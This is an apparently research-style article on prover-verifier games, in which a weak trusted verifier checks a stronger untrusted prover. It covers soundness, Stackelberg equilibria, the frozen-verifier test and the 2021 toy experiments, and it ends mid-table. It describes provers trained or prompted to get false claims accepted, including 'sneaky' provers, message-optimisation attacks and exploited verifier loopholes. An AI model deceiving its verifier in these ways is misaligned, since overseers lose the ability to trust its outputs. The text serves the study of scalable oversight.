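# Can game-theoretic equilibria make a learned verifier robust to a prover optimised against it?

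## What it means for a verifier to withstand optimised persuasion

A prover-verifier game trains two machine-learning models against each other. The prover, which is stronger but untrusted, receives an input and writes a message supporting a claim about it. The verifier, which is weaker but trusted, reads both the input and the message and accepts or rejects the claim. Training rewards the verifier for correct decisions and the prover, at least in part, for getting its claims accepted. The idea comes from interactive proofs, developed in complexity theory in the 1980s, in which a computer of limited power questions a much more powerful one whose answers may be false. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied it to neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, hoping that the two models would arrive at a checking procedure that no prover can cheat. What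 such a procedure would guarantee depends on what "no prover" means, and researchers use the phrase in several senses.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an everyday example. An AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser has no time to review all of it, but she can list the requirements it must meet (this session fits that speaker's availability, these two sessions with a shared speaker do not overlap), draw one at random, and ask the system for the relevant entries. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim fails, however well the system argues. If at least one of the $J$ requirements is broken, a random draw finds a broken one with probability at least $1/J$. A single draw is therefore weak evidence. If one requirement in 100 is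 broken, she needs 299 independent draws to push the chance of missing it below 5%, which is more work than checking all 100 once. But the probability of finding a broken requirement does not depend on the prover's skill.

A learned verifier has no such list. Training produces its decision rule, which is encoded in a network's weights, and nobody can point to a reason why it must reject a false claim.

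### Completeness, soundness and the rates that stand in for them

A verifier is complete if some prover can get every true claim accepted. It is sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted. A researcher can demonstrate completeness on a set of claims by producing one prover that succeeds, but soundness must hold against all provers, including those nobody has built yet.

Both definitions usually allow some error. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) requires the verifier to accept each true claim from the intended prover with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$, and to reject each false claim from any prover with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$. It also requires $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$, which rules out a verifier that decides by flipping a coin.

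Experiments report shares over a finite set of claims:

- Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts.
- Specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects.
- Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true.
- Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are right.

Anil and colleagues restate completeness as the possibility of perfect recall and soundness as a guarantee of perfect precision. Specificity is a better measure of soundness, because precision also depends on how many of the claims were true. Their results tables report a "precision" of 0.0 beside a recall of 1.0. That figure must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true claim has some true claims among its acceptances, so its precision cannot be zero.

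Even high specificity does not guarantee soundness, because specificity is an average over false claims, while soundness constrains each one separately. A verifier with a specificity of 98% might reject every false claim 98% of the time, or it might always reject 98 false claims in 100 and always accept the other two. In the second case, anyone who knows those two claims can get them accepted at will. Hammond and Adam-Day draw the same distinction between expected loss, which ordinary training minimises, and worst-case loss, which a proof system must keep low.

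### Every prover, a class of provers, or the attacks tried

The strongest form of soundness holds against every prover. Zhang and colleagues prove such a result for a review made up of checks like the organiser's. Each check has a number $\bar q<1$, an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes it, allowing for mistakes by the human who carries it out. The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1, multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after each pass, rejects at the first failure, and accepts once the value reaches $1/\delta$. For a false claim, the expected evidence value never rises from one check to the next, whatever the prover answers, so the probability that the reviewer accepts the claim is at most $\delta$, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. With $\bar q=1/2$ and $\delta=5\%$, five passes in a row are enough for acceptance, since $2^5=32$ exceeds 20. The difficulty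 is justifying $\bar q$ for the task at hand.

A weaker form of robustness holds against every prover in a stated class. In cryptography, the class is often provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) contains a soundness proof for a protocol in which the prover commits to a long list of answers by sending a short hash of it, and the verifier then asks to see a random few. A prover with enough computing power to find two lists with the same hash could swap its answers after seeing which ones the verifier picked, so the proof has to exclude such provers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to write checkable solutions to school mathematics problems. Their class was all provers from the same model family as the helpful one. They wanted to know whether one system can trust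 another of a certain size, architecture and training, so they did not need to consider stronger adversaries.

The weakest form of robustness holds only against attacks that somebody has tried. Kirchner and colleagues fall back on it in their experiments, where they require a low rate of false acceptances on inputs produced with limited optimisation. They call their own attacks "far from complete" and know of no simple way to test every deceptive prover in the family.

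A theorem can give the first two forms, while an experiment can normally give only the third. Zhang and colleagues report both a theorem and an experiment. In the experiment, they told one language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, with a smaller unchanged model (Claude Haiku 4.5) as verifier. The verifier accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When the prover was also told that its verifier was a smaller model, the count was 18 (9.1%). They point out that these rates cover two particular strategies and do not estimate the bound that their theorem needs. Even if a strategy had failed all 198 times, the usual 95% upper limit on its success rate would be about 1.5%, and that limit would apply only to that strategy.

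The one exception is a message space small enough to search exhaustively, where the search is as good as a proof. This is of little use for language models, because a 100-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$ forms.

Theorems cover a learned verifier only if somebody shows that the network meets their premises. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies fixed language models as both prover and verifier, makes no formal claim of completeness or soundness, because a language model working near the limit of its competence may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses learning theory to show that a verifier trained on random, labelled reasoning traces can have a guarantee about its average error on such traces. To guarantee that a verifier never accepts a faulty trace, the paper's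 proofs use further conditions, such as a finite space of reasoning steps.

### Why accuracy during training is poor evidence

Anil and colleagues warn that high accuracy at the end of training does not show that a verifier is robust, even though the prover has been trying to fool it throughout. The verifier may have learned to rely on a surface feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the right answer but proves nothing. For example, if the prover tends to state the units at every step when its claim is true but not when it is false, a verifier can score well by looking for units without checking any argument. They add that a checking procedure should also hold up against provers more capable than the one in training, about which training accuracy gives no information.

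Kirchner and colleagues measured how strong a tell can get. In their game, one prover plays two roles, "helpful" (write correct solutions) and "sneaky" (write incorrect ones that pass), so a solution's role is a good guide to its correctness. They trained a very small network to guess the role from the text and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last. An easy tell was therefore there for the verifier to learn in early rounds, but this doesn't show that the verifier relied on it. Kirchner and colleagues do suspect that such easily separable samples don't improve the verifier's robustness.

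Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims. At the end of training, it accepts 980 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones. A researcher then freezes the verifier's weights and continues optimising the prover to win acceptance. The prover's arguments for false claims no longer contain the sign that the verifier relied on to reject them, and the verifier now accepts 600 of the false claims.

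| | End of training | After optimising the prover |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (of 1,000) | 980 | 980 |
| False claims accepted (of 1,000) | 20 | 600 |
| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| Specificity | 98% | 40% |
| Precision | 98% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 69% |

The verifier is the same network in both columns. Accuracy falls by 29 points, half the 58-point fall in specificity, because half of the claims are true and the attack doesn't affect those. If fewer of the claims were false, the damage would barely show in accuracy. For example, if there were 1,000 true claims and 10 false ones, and the verifier accepted 6 of the false ones, accuracy would be 97.4% and precision 99.4%, but specificity would still be 40%.

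### Best responses and equilibria

Game theory precisely describes what went wrong between the two columns. Let $v$ be the verifier's strategy, $p$ the prover's, and $L_v$ and $L_p$ the losses they minimise. In the game of Anil and colleagues, $L_v$ is the average negative log-probability that the verifier assigns to the correct answer, and $L_p$ is the same with "accept" in place of the correct answer.

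A best response is the strategy that serves a player best against a fixed strategy of the other. For the prover it is

$$\mathrm{BR}(v)=\arg\min_{p} L_p(v,p).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other:

$$p^*\in\arg\min_{p} L_p(v^*,p),\qquad v^*\in\arg\min_{v} L_v(v,p^*).$$

In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium the verifier commits first, and it chooses the strategy that does best once the prover has made its best response:

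$$v^*\in\arg\min_{v} L_v\bigl(v,\mathrm{BR}(v)\bigr),\qquad p^*=\mathrm{BR}(v^*).$$

(Where the prover has several best responses, Hammond and Adam-Day count the one that is worst for the verifier.)

At a Nash equilibrium, the verifier only has to do well against the prover's current strategy. In the Stackelberg version, its loss depends on how the prover responds to its strategy, so a rule that works only until the prover adapts scores badly. The 2021 theorems link soundness to Stackelberg equilibria, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) still targets them. The verifier in the example does badly by the Stackelberg standard. If the original prover could have played the optimised prover's strategy, the pair at the end of training was not a Nash equilibrium either, because the prover still had a better reply.

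### What a frozen-verifier test can establish

The procedure in the example is the frozen-verifier test, which Anil and colleagues proposed together with the game. Fix $v$, then search for a prover that gets false claims accepted. Let $A(v,p)$ be the share of false claims that $v$ accepts from $p$, and let $\hat p$ be the prover that the search turns up within some class $P$. Then

$$A(v,\hat p)\;\le\;\max_{p\in P}A(v,p).$$

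The right-hand side is the damage that a best-responding attacker would do. The test yields the left-hand side, an estimate that can fall short and, sampling error aside, cannot overshoot. In the example, 600 acceptances out of 1,000 mean that the worst case is at least 60%, and no better attack could make that figure go down. If the average over false claims is 60%, at least one claim gets through with probability 60% or more, so the verifier is not sound at any allowance below that. (Strictly, the 20 acceptances at the end of training had already refuted soundness with no allowance at all.)

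A failed attack does not prove that no successful attack exists, because the search may have stopped too early, started in the wrong place, or got stuck. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, found no exploit within 8,000 training steps against verifiers that were one hundredth the size of the prover and had been through the first round. This gives a rough idea of how much training an attack of that type would need, but it covers only 8,000 steps of three particular attacks. Anil and colleagues likewise caution that their own tests may have missed false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find.

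The test comes in two forms. In the first, the researcher keeps training the prover against the frozen verifier, so a single network must produce a deceptive message for every input, including inputs it has not seen before. In the second, called message optimisation, the researcher starts from the prover's message for one input and adjusts the message directly to raise the verifier's acceptance score, repeating this separately for each input. Anil and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to adjust the messages.

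Message optimisation is usually the harder form to pass. Write $a(x,z)$ for the probability that the verifier accepts message $z$ on a false claim $x$. For any prover $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_z a(x,z)\Bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[a(x,p(x))\bigr],$$

because the left side picks the best message for each claim separately, while a network has to make do with one set of weights for all of them. In terms of the game, the optimised message corresponds to a prover that knows the input before it chooses its strategy. The search can also reach messages that no trained prover would write. The early experiments fit this. On a small image task, the verifier of Anil and colleagues was perfect against a retrained prover well before it reached its best result against optimised messages, which was 0.99.

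However, the inequality assumes a perfect search over messages, and real searches are local. Searching over text is also much harder because a word cannot change by a small amount and the gradient gives only indirect guidance. A retrained prover can discover a trick on one claim and reuse it on a thousand others, whereas a separate search for each claim would have to find it every time. A verifier that has passed one form of the test may therefore still fail the other. Kirchner and colleagues tested their frozen verifiers only against retrained provers, and they say a fuller evaluation would include the common white-box and black-box attacks on language models.

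## Who moves first: the equilibrium theorems of 2021

In the game that Anil and colleagues analysed, the whole conversation is one message: the prover sends $p(x)$ about the input $x$, and the verifier cannot ask anything back. The verifier accepts, with some probability $v(x,p(x))$, the claim that the answer to a yes-or-no question about $x$ is "yes". Let $y$ be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The two losses are then

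$$L_v=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[-y\log v(x,p(x))-(1-y)\log\bigl(1-v(x,p(x))\bigr)\bigr],\qquad L_p=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[-\log v(x,p(x))\bigr].$$

The two players have the same loss on a true claim, so they cooperate, but their interests conflict on a false one. If the verifier accepts with probability 0.9, both players lose 0.11 on a true claim (in natural logarithms), but on a false claim the prover loses 0.11 and the verifier loses 2.30. If the verifier accepts with probability zero, the prover's loss is infinite, which complicates the proofs.

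The verifier has a set of deterministic rules, each of which takes an input and a message and either accepts or rejects. The set might be all Boolean circuits up to a certain size, and it always includes "always accept" and "always reject". The verifier is weak only in that this set is limited. Its strategy is a weighted mixture of the rules, and the weights determine the probability that it accepts.

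### Eight orders of play

To "move" in this game is to choose a strategy, which for a neural network means its weights. The prover always speaks before the verifier decides, but the order in which they commit to strategies can vary, as can whether they learn the problem instance (the input and its labels) before or after they commit. These variations give eight games. For each one, Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium (in their terms, whether equilibrium is necessary) and whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol (whether it is sufficient).

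| Order of choices | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover and verifier together, instance | Yes | No | Verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Prover sends nothing informative |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
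| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

In the four games at the bottom, the verifier chooses its rule when it already knows the instance. It picks "always accept" if the claim is true and "always reject" if it is false, so its loss on that instance is zero even though it checks nothing. A weak verifier can do this, despite supposedly being unable to decide whether the claim is true, because the formalism limits which rules it may use but not how it chooses among them. An equilibrium contains the rule with the lowest loss, however hard that rule would be to find.

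Anil and colleagues also conclude that a complete and sound pair need not be an equilibrium in these four games, which looks too strong. Such a pair also gives the verifier zero loss on a known instance, and the prover cannot improve on it, so it remains an equilibrium alongside the trivial ones. They do not argue for this conclusion separately, and may be relying on a footnote where they assume, for simplicity, that equilibria are unique.

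### A leading prover says nothing

Anil and colleagues use a small counterexample to settle the case in which the prover commits first. The input is a fair coin, 0 or 1, and the claim is that it shows 1. The possible messages are 0, 1 and 2, and the prover can either report the coin truthfully or always send 2. The verifier does not look at the coin. It has three rules, which it can also mix: accept only on message 1, always reject, or always accept.

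The prover cannot send 1 when the coin shows 0. This restriction represents the fact that a false claim has no valid proof. The protocol in which the prover reports the coin truthfully and the verifier accepts only on 1 is therefore complete and sound.

Now let the prover commit first:

| Prover commits to | Verifier's best response | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the coin | Accept only on 1 | $0$ | $\tfrac12\cdot\infty+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\infty$ |
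| Always sending 2 | Accept with probability ½ | $\log 2$ | $-\tfrac12\log\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log\tfrac12=\log 2$ |

A truthful prover enables the verifier to reject every false claim with certainty, which gives the prover an infinite loss. If the prover always sends the same empty message, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. (The proof prints this as 1, which is $\log 2$ in base 2.) So a prover that moves first sends the empty message. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

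The result doesn't depend on the coin being fair. Suppose the verifier can tell nothing from the input itself, and let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true. Once the prover has committed, the verifier does best by accepting message $m$ with probability $q(m)$, the chance that the claim is true given $m$. Whatever the prover committed to, $q(m)$ averages out at $\pi$. Because $-\log$ is a convex function,

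$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(m)\bigr]\;\ge\;-\log \pi,$$

with equality only if every message leaves the verifier at $\pi$. Any information at all makes the prover worse off on average.

The same pattern appears in an economic model where a sender commits to a way of generating evidence and a receiver then acts on it. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* gives an example where the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, so no experiment benefits the sender if the two start from the same prior. The prover's payoff here, $\log q$, is also concave.

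With other payoffs, the prover may do better by talking. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who gains 1 from a conviction and nothing from an acquittal, and a judge who wants to get the verdict right. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. With no evidence, the judge always acquits. With full disclosure, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better by committing to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It then reports "guilty" 60% of the time ($0.3+0.7\times\tfrac37$). Half of those defendants are guilty, so a judge who convicts at even odds convicts them all. The leading prover's silence therefore results from the log loss. But a different payoff would not obviously give a sound protocol, because half of the convictions in this example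 are wrong.

Letting the prover move first is not always a mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a protocol in which the prover, Alice, commits first and her opponent, Bob, responds. If Alice always answers correctly, she wins against any Bob, however much computing power he has, so committing first does not hurt her. In the 2021 game, by contrast, if an honest prover commits first, the verifier rejects every false claim, and those rejections increase the prover's loss.

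### A verifier that ignores the prover

If the two players choose at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. The coin game has a good one, in which the prover reports the coin and the verifier accepts only on 1. It also has a bad one, in which the prover always sends 2 and the verifier ignores the message and accepts with probability ½. The bad one is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. If the prover starts reporting the coin, the verifier still ignores it and the prover still loses $\log 2$. If the verifier starts accepting only on 1, it rejects every true claim, since the message is always 2, and its loss becomes infinite. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Game theorists call it a pooling equilibrium, meaning that the sender sends the same message in every state of the world.

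Their Theorem 3 therefore covers only one direction. A complete and sound pair is always a Nash equilibrium, because the verifier's loss is already zero and the prover cannot gain by changing its messages. The verifier already accepts every true claim, and no message would make it accept a false one. But finding a Nash equilibrium does not show that the protocol is sound.

### Why it helps to let the verifier commit

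A verifier that moves first does not have this problem. It can commit to "accept only on 1" even while the prover is sending 2, because the prover will then adapt. Theorem 2 covers the two games in which the verifier leads and learns the instance only afterwards. In these games, a pair of strategies is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it is a complete and sound protocol.

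The theorem assumes that the available rules include a perfect rule $v^*$, which is complete and sound with no allowance for error. Let $p^*$ be a prover strategy that gets $v^*$ to accept every true claim. One direction of the proof is short. If the verifier commits to $v^*$ and the prover responds with $p^*$, the verifier's loss is zero, so it cannot do better by committing to another rule. The prover cannot lower its own loss either, so the pair is an equilibrium.

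For the other direction, a leading verifier can always get a loss of zero by committing to $v^*$, so its loss at an equilibrium must be zero. Suppose it nevertheless gives weight $w>0$ to a defective rule.

- If the rule is incomplete, there is a true claim $x$ that no message can get it to accept. The mixture then accepts $x$ with probability at most $1-w$.
- If the rule is unsound, there is a false claim $x$ and a message that gets it accepted. The best-responding prover sends that message or a better one, and the mixture accepts $x$ with probability at least $w$.

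In both cases the verifier loses at least $-\Pr(x)\log(1-w)$, which is positive if $x$ ever occurs. It could lower its loss by switching to $v^*$, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

(The published proof adds that any mixture of complete and sound rules has zero loss. That isn't quite right, because two perfect rules might demand proofs in incompatible formats, and an even mixture of them would then reject each true claim half the time. The theorem survives, since the verifier can put all its weight on one of them.)

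Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. This isn't true of games in general, but it holds here because the verifier's loss is already at its minimum, so it could not gain by changing its strategy while the prover's stayed fixed. Computing how the prover's best response shifts with the verifier's weights takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues instead train for a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it is also a Stackelberg one. The check is the frozen-verifier test, which has one form for each of the two good orders of play. Retraining the prover corresponds to "verifier, prover, instance", and message optimisation corresponds to "verifier, instance, prover".

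### The prover that has nothing left to lose

The proof has a gap for one of those two orders. Suppose that in the coin game the verifier commits to "accept only on 1", and the prover chooses its strategy before it sees the coin. If the prover reports the coin, its loss is infinite, because half the time the coin shows 0 and the verifier accepts with probability zero. Its loss is also infinite if it always sends 2, so it has no incentive to supply the proofs that the verifier needs. The same happens with any perfectly sound verifier, as long as false claims sometimes occur.

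Which half of the theorem fails depends on how one treats ties. If ties count against the verifier, as they do for Hammond and Adam-Day, the prover might always send 2. "Accept only on 1" then has infinite loss, so the complete and sound protocol is not an equilibrium and the "necessary" half fails. If ties favour the verifier, the "sufficient" half fails. For example, a verifier might always reject one false claim but have a loophole for another. The first claim already makes the prover's loss infinite, so the prover gains nothing by using the loophole, and the unsound verifier may have zero loss.

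The footnote about unique equilibria hides this problem, and there are easy repairs. One is to let the prover see the instance before it chooses. On a true claim it then strictly prefers the message that works, and on a false claim it uses any loophole there is. Another is for the verifier to give a small weight $\varepsilon$ to "always accept". In the coin game, the prover's losses become

$$\text{report the coin: } -\tfrac12\log\varepsilon,\qquad \text{always send 2: } -\log\varepsilon,$$

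and truth is strictly better. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ they are 2.3 and 4.6, while the verifier's own loss is only 0.005. A smaller $\varepsilon$ always improves on a larger one, but $\varepsilon=0$ brings back the tie, so if ties count against the verifier there is no exact equilibrium at all, only better and better approximations. A neural network whose output layer never gives a probability of exactly zero is automatically in this position.

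The proof also assumes that a best-responding prover uses every loophole, which is right if the prover can choose a message for each input separately. A prover with a limited set of strategies might have to give up convincing the verifier of several true claims to convince it of one false one. It may then leave the loophole unused, and the loophole would not show up in the verifier's loss.

### Near-equilibrium and rare claims

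The theorem requires the verifier's loss to be exactly zero, and no training run achieves that. Suppose instead that the loss against a best-responding prover is a small number $\delta$. For a false claim $x$ that occurs with probability $\Pr(x)$, let $a(x)$ be the highest acceptance probability that any message can achieve. This claim alone contributes $-\Pr(x)\log(1-a(x))$ to the loss, so

$$a(x)\;\le\;1-e^{-\delta/\Pr(x)}.$$

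If $\delta=0.01$ and half of all claims are false, the acceptance probability averaged over the false claims is at most about 2%. But the bound is 63% for a claim that makes up 1% of the inputs, and 99.995% for one that makes up 0.1%. For a claim that never occurs in the training distribution, the bound is 100%, even when $\delta$ is zero.

That last case is a mismatch in the theorem itself. Its definitions of completeness and soundness cover every input, while its losses are averages over inputs drawn from a distribution. A verifier can accept every false claim of probability zero without affecting its loss, so the equivalence holds only for inputs with nonzero probability. This matters because an untrusted prover can choose which claims to make, so the claims a verifier meets in use may not come from the same distribution.

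At an exact equilibrium of the 2021 game, therefore, no prover can make the verifier accept any false claim that occurs, while a near-equilibrium limits false acceptance only on average over claims. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that approximate equilibria need more work, and warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

The perfect rule must also be deterministic and never accept a false claim, and Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this severely limits what the theorem covers. If a problem has a proof system with no soundness error, it belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a true "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A filled-in sudoku grid is a proof of this kind. Interactive proofs can handle much harder problems because they allow a small chance of error, which repeated questioning can shrink. Anil and colleagues say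 that their one-message game is closest to NP, but add that NP includes some sophisticated protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day use a four-input example to show that the equivalence can fail in both directions when verifiers are randomised and some error is allowed.

### Does the equilibrium create a robust verifier?

The theorem leans hardest on the assumption that $v^*$ exists. To see how much work it does, let the prover choose any message after seeing the instance. It will pick whichever one maximises the chance of acceptance, on true and false claims alike. Write

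$$A_v(x)=\max_m v(x,m)$$

for that maximum. The leading verifier then faces

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[-y\log A_v(x)-(1-y)\log(1-A_v(x))\bigr],$$

which is the ordinary log loss of a classifier that predicts $A_v(x)$. The prover has dropped out. What remains is a choice among the available verifiers, scored by how well "some message would get this accepted" predicts "this is true".

If the stock contains a perfect rule, the minimum is zero and the equilibrium picks that rule or an equally good one. If it doesn't, the equilibrium is still well defined, but soundness no longer follows. Suppose there are 100 equally likely claims, 50 true and 50 false. The best rule in the stock accepts every true claim given the right proof and rejects 49 of the false ones whatever the message, but one message fools it on the last. The only other rules are the constant ones. The verifier does best by giving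 some weight $w$ to "always reject", and its loss is

$$-\tfrac{50}{100}\log(1-w)-\tfrac{1}{100}\log w,$$

which is lowest at $w=1/51$. At the exact equilibrium, then, the verifier accepts the last false claim with probability 50/51, or 98%. Its probabilities are well calibrated, since 50 of the 51 claims that can get through are true. But anyone who knows which false claim has the loophole can exploit it almost every time, and more training would not help, because there is no better rule to find.

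So the equilibrium selects a robust verifier that was already available. Later theorems of the same type rely on the same step. In Kirchner and colleagues' version for helpful and sneaky provers, the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero because zero loss is attainable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* states explicitly in its proof that zero is attainable because one of the available verifiers is a perfect classifier. The equilibrium verifier can differ from that classifier, but it must have the same loss.

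Selecting among the available rules is still useful. In the coin game, the verifier has the same three rules whoever moves first, but the order of play decides whether it ends up guessing or checking. For some problems, one can also argue that a good rule is available. Anil and colleagues point to tasks with large search spaces, such as finding a subset of numbers with a given sum, where a small network could check a solution but not find one. They also prove that gradient descent reaches the good pair in a simple game much like the coin game. For a language model that judges open-ended work, nobody has shown that any setting of its weights implements a perfect checking rule.

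## Two small experiments with a frozen verifier

The 2021 theorems describe good equilibria, but they don't show that gradient descent finds one. Anil and colleagues tested whether it does on two toy tasks: a game with two possible inputs, and a search for a small pattern in a 10-by-10 image. Each task has a perfect checking rule that is easy to describe, so the experiments test whether training can find a rule known to exist.

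### The binary erasure channel

The first task is a larger version of the coin game. It is named after the binary erasure channel in coding theory, which either delivers a bit correctly or marks it as lost. In this task, the prover decides whether the bit gets through. As before, the input is a fair coin, the claim is that it shows 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message, here called a token. The prover can send token 1 only when the input is 1, and token 0 only when it is 0. It can send any other token with either input, so these tokens prove nothing and are called empty.

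In the coin game, the prover had two fixed strategies. In this one it has a probability for each token, which gradient descent can adjust a little at a time. Anil and colleagues also add label smoothing to the verifier's loss, which keeps its answers slightly away from certainty. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the smoothing and $r$ is the share of a token's appearances that come with a true claim, the verifier does best by accepting that token with probability

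$$q=\frac{r+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and the prover starts by telling the truth half the time on each input and sending an empty token otherwise. Token 1 appears only with true claims, so $r=1$ and the verifier accepts it with probability $1.1/1.2=0.917$. For token 0, $r=0$ and the acceptance probability is 0.083. The empty token appears equally often with true and false claims, so the verifier accepts it with probability 0.5.

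A prover can therefore improve its chances by moving from the empty token to token 1 if its claim is true, or from token 0 to the empty token if its claim is false. As provers make these moves, the empty token increasingly appears with false claims, and the verifier accepts it less and less.

| Prover's habits | Token 0 | Empty token | Token 1 | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful half the time on each input | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.917 | 0.99 |
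| Truthful on 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.917 | 1.06 |
| Truthful on all true claims | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 1.29 |

The middle columns give the verifier's probability of acceptance. In the last row, no token works better than the truth for a prover with a false claim, and the verifier has the right rule, apart from smoothing.

According to Theorem 4, gradient descent ends at this last row whenever the prover starts with a positive probability of sending every allowed token. This condition rules out starting at the bad Nash equilibrium, where the prover sends only empty tokens. The proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that it is always adapted to the prover's current strategy. Smoothing keeps every token's acceptance probability above zero, which prevents the case where the prover's loss is already infinite and cannot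 get worse.

The last column of the table shows that the prover's loss rises along this route, even though each step lowers its loss against the current verifier. This happens because the verifier adjusts after each step. For example, if the prover in the first row raises its truthfulness on true claims from 50% to 60%, its average loss falls from 0.99 to 0.96 with the verifier held fixed. After the verifier adjusts, the empty token's acceptance probability is 0.45 instead of 0.50, and the prover's loss is 1.00, slightly higher than the original 0.99.

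A prover that moves first takes the verifier's adjustment into account, and this reverses the result. Theorem 5 states that gradient descent then leads the prover to send only empty tokens, whatever the input. Its average loss is 0.69, roughly half its loss under the sound protocol. This is the flood-the-zone failure again, this time reached by gradient descent. The two theorems have the same rules, losses and starting point, and differ only in whether the prover's gradient includes the verifier's response.

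Anil and colleagues then played the game with small neural networks and 16 tokens, 14 of them empty. They updated the verifier five times for each update of the prover, in keeping with the proof. The verifier soon learned that token 0 goes with the answer 0, and learned the full rule at around iteration 400. Training was more delicate than the theorem might suggest, and they report that the Adam optimiser, a large batch size and a wider network were all crucial.

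This is a fair test of the convergence theorem but very weak evidence about persuasion. The verifier never sees the input, so it must treat a token the same way whether the claim is true or false. If it accepts some token when the input is 1, an attacker who could send that token when the input is 0 would always win, and training could not prevent it. The verifier is sound only because the channel stops the attacker from sending that token when the input is 0.

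### Telling the verifier where to look

In the second task, FindThePlus, the verifier can check the prover's message against the input. Each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue cells and contains exactly one plus sign, three cells wide and three high, which is either all red or all blue. The prover claims that the plus is blue. (That is how the figures show it. The paper's results section has the two colours the other way round.)

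The prover is a convolutional network that sees the whole image and sends a message of 32 numbers. The verifier has four viewing windows, and the message can affect its decision only by moving them. Each window computes a horizontal and vertical shift from the message, moves there and magnifies the patch by a factor of two. A linear classifier then reads the four magnified patches and accepts or rejects. The windows follow the design in *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015), which introduced a component that can shift, rotate or rescale an image inside a network while letting gradients through.

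A linear classifier adds up a weighted score for each cell, so it can recognise a plus at a fixed position but can't search the image for one. The prover has to bring the plus to that position, but it can't create a blue plus where there is none. In an image with a red plus, every patch the prover could point to lacks at least one of the five blue cells, so the best it can do is find a near miss, such as a patch with four. A perfect rule is therefore to accept only if all five cells are blue.

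As in the erasure channel, the set-up limits how the prover can lie. But this verifier has more to learn, because it must work out how to read positions from the messages and set its threshold so that a near miss fails.

Anil and colleagues first trained the prover for 100 steps to classify the images itself, until it was right about 80% of the time, so that its early messages would carry some information about the answer. Without this, the verifier might learn to ignore the prover, which is the coordination problem from the theory. Training the prover fully in advance made the results worse. The researchers describe aids such as this brief pretraining as useful but not essential.

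During the game, they updated both networks once per round at first. Whenever the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for 20 rounds, they gave the prover an additional step, up to 15 per round. The extra steps helped turn nearly robust verifiers into fully robust ones. But they also meant that the prover could receive many more updates than the verifier, while the proof of Theorem 4 assumes that the verifier learns faster. The FindThePlus results therefore come from a method that the convergence theorem does not cover.

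Pictures of the patches suggest that the verifier did learn to check. When the image contained a blue plus, one window kept showing it in the same position. When it didn't, the prover directed the window to a patch that looked as much like one as possible. These are only a few examples, but they are more informative because the architecture gives the verifier access to the message only through the patches.

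### Two attacks on each verifier

Anil and colleagues ran both forms of the frozen-verifier test on each verifier. In the first, they retrained the prover for 500 steps, and in the second, they optimised the messages with L-BFGS. Each form imitates one of the two good orders of play.

As a baseline, they trained a second pair of networks on each task collaboratively, rewarding the prover when the verifier answered correctly. They then ran the same attacks on that verifier.

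| Task | Attack | Order of play it imitates | Recall / specificity, game-trained | Recall / specificity, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Retrained prover | Verifier, prover, instance | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
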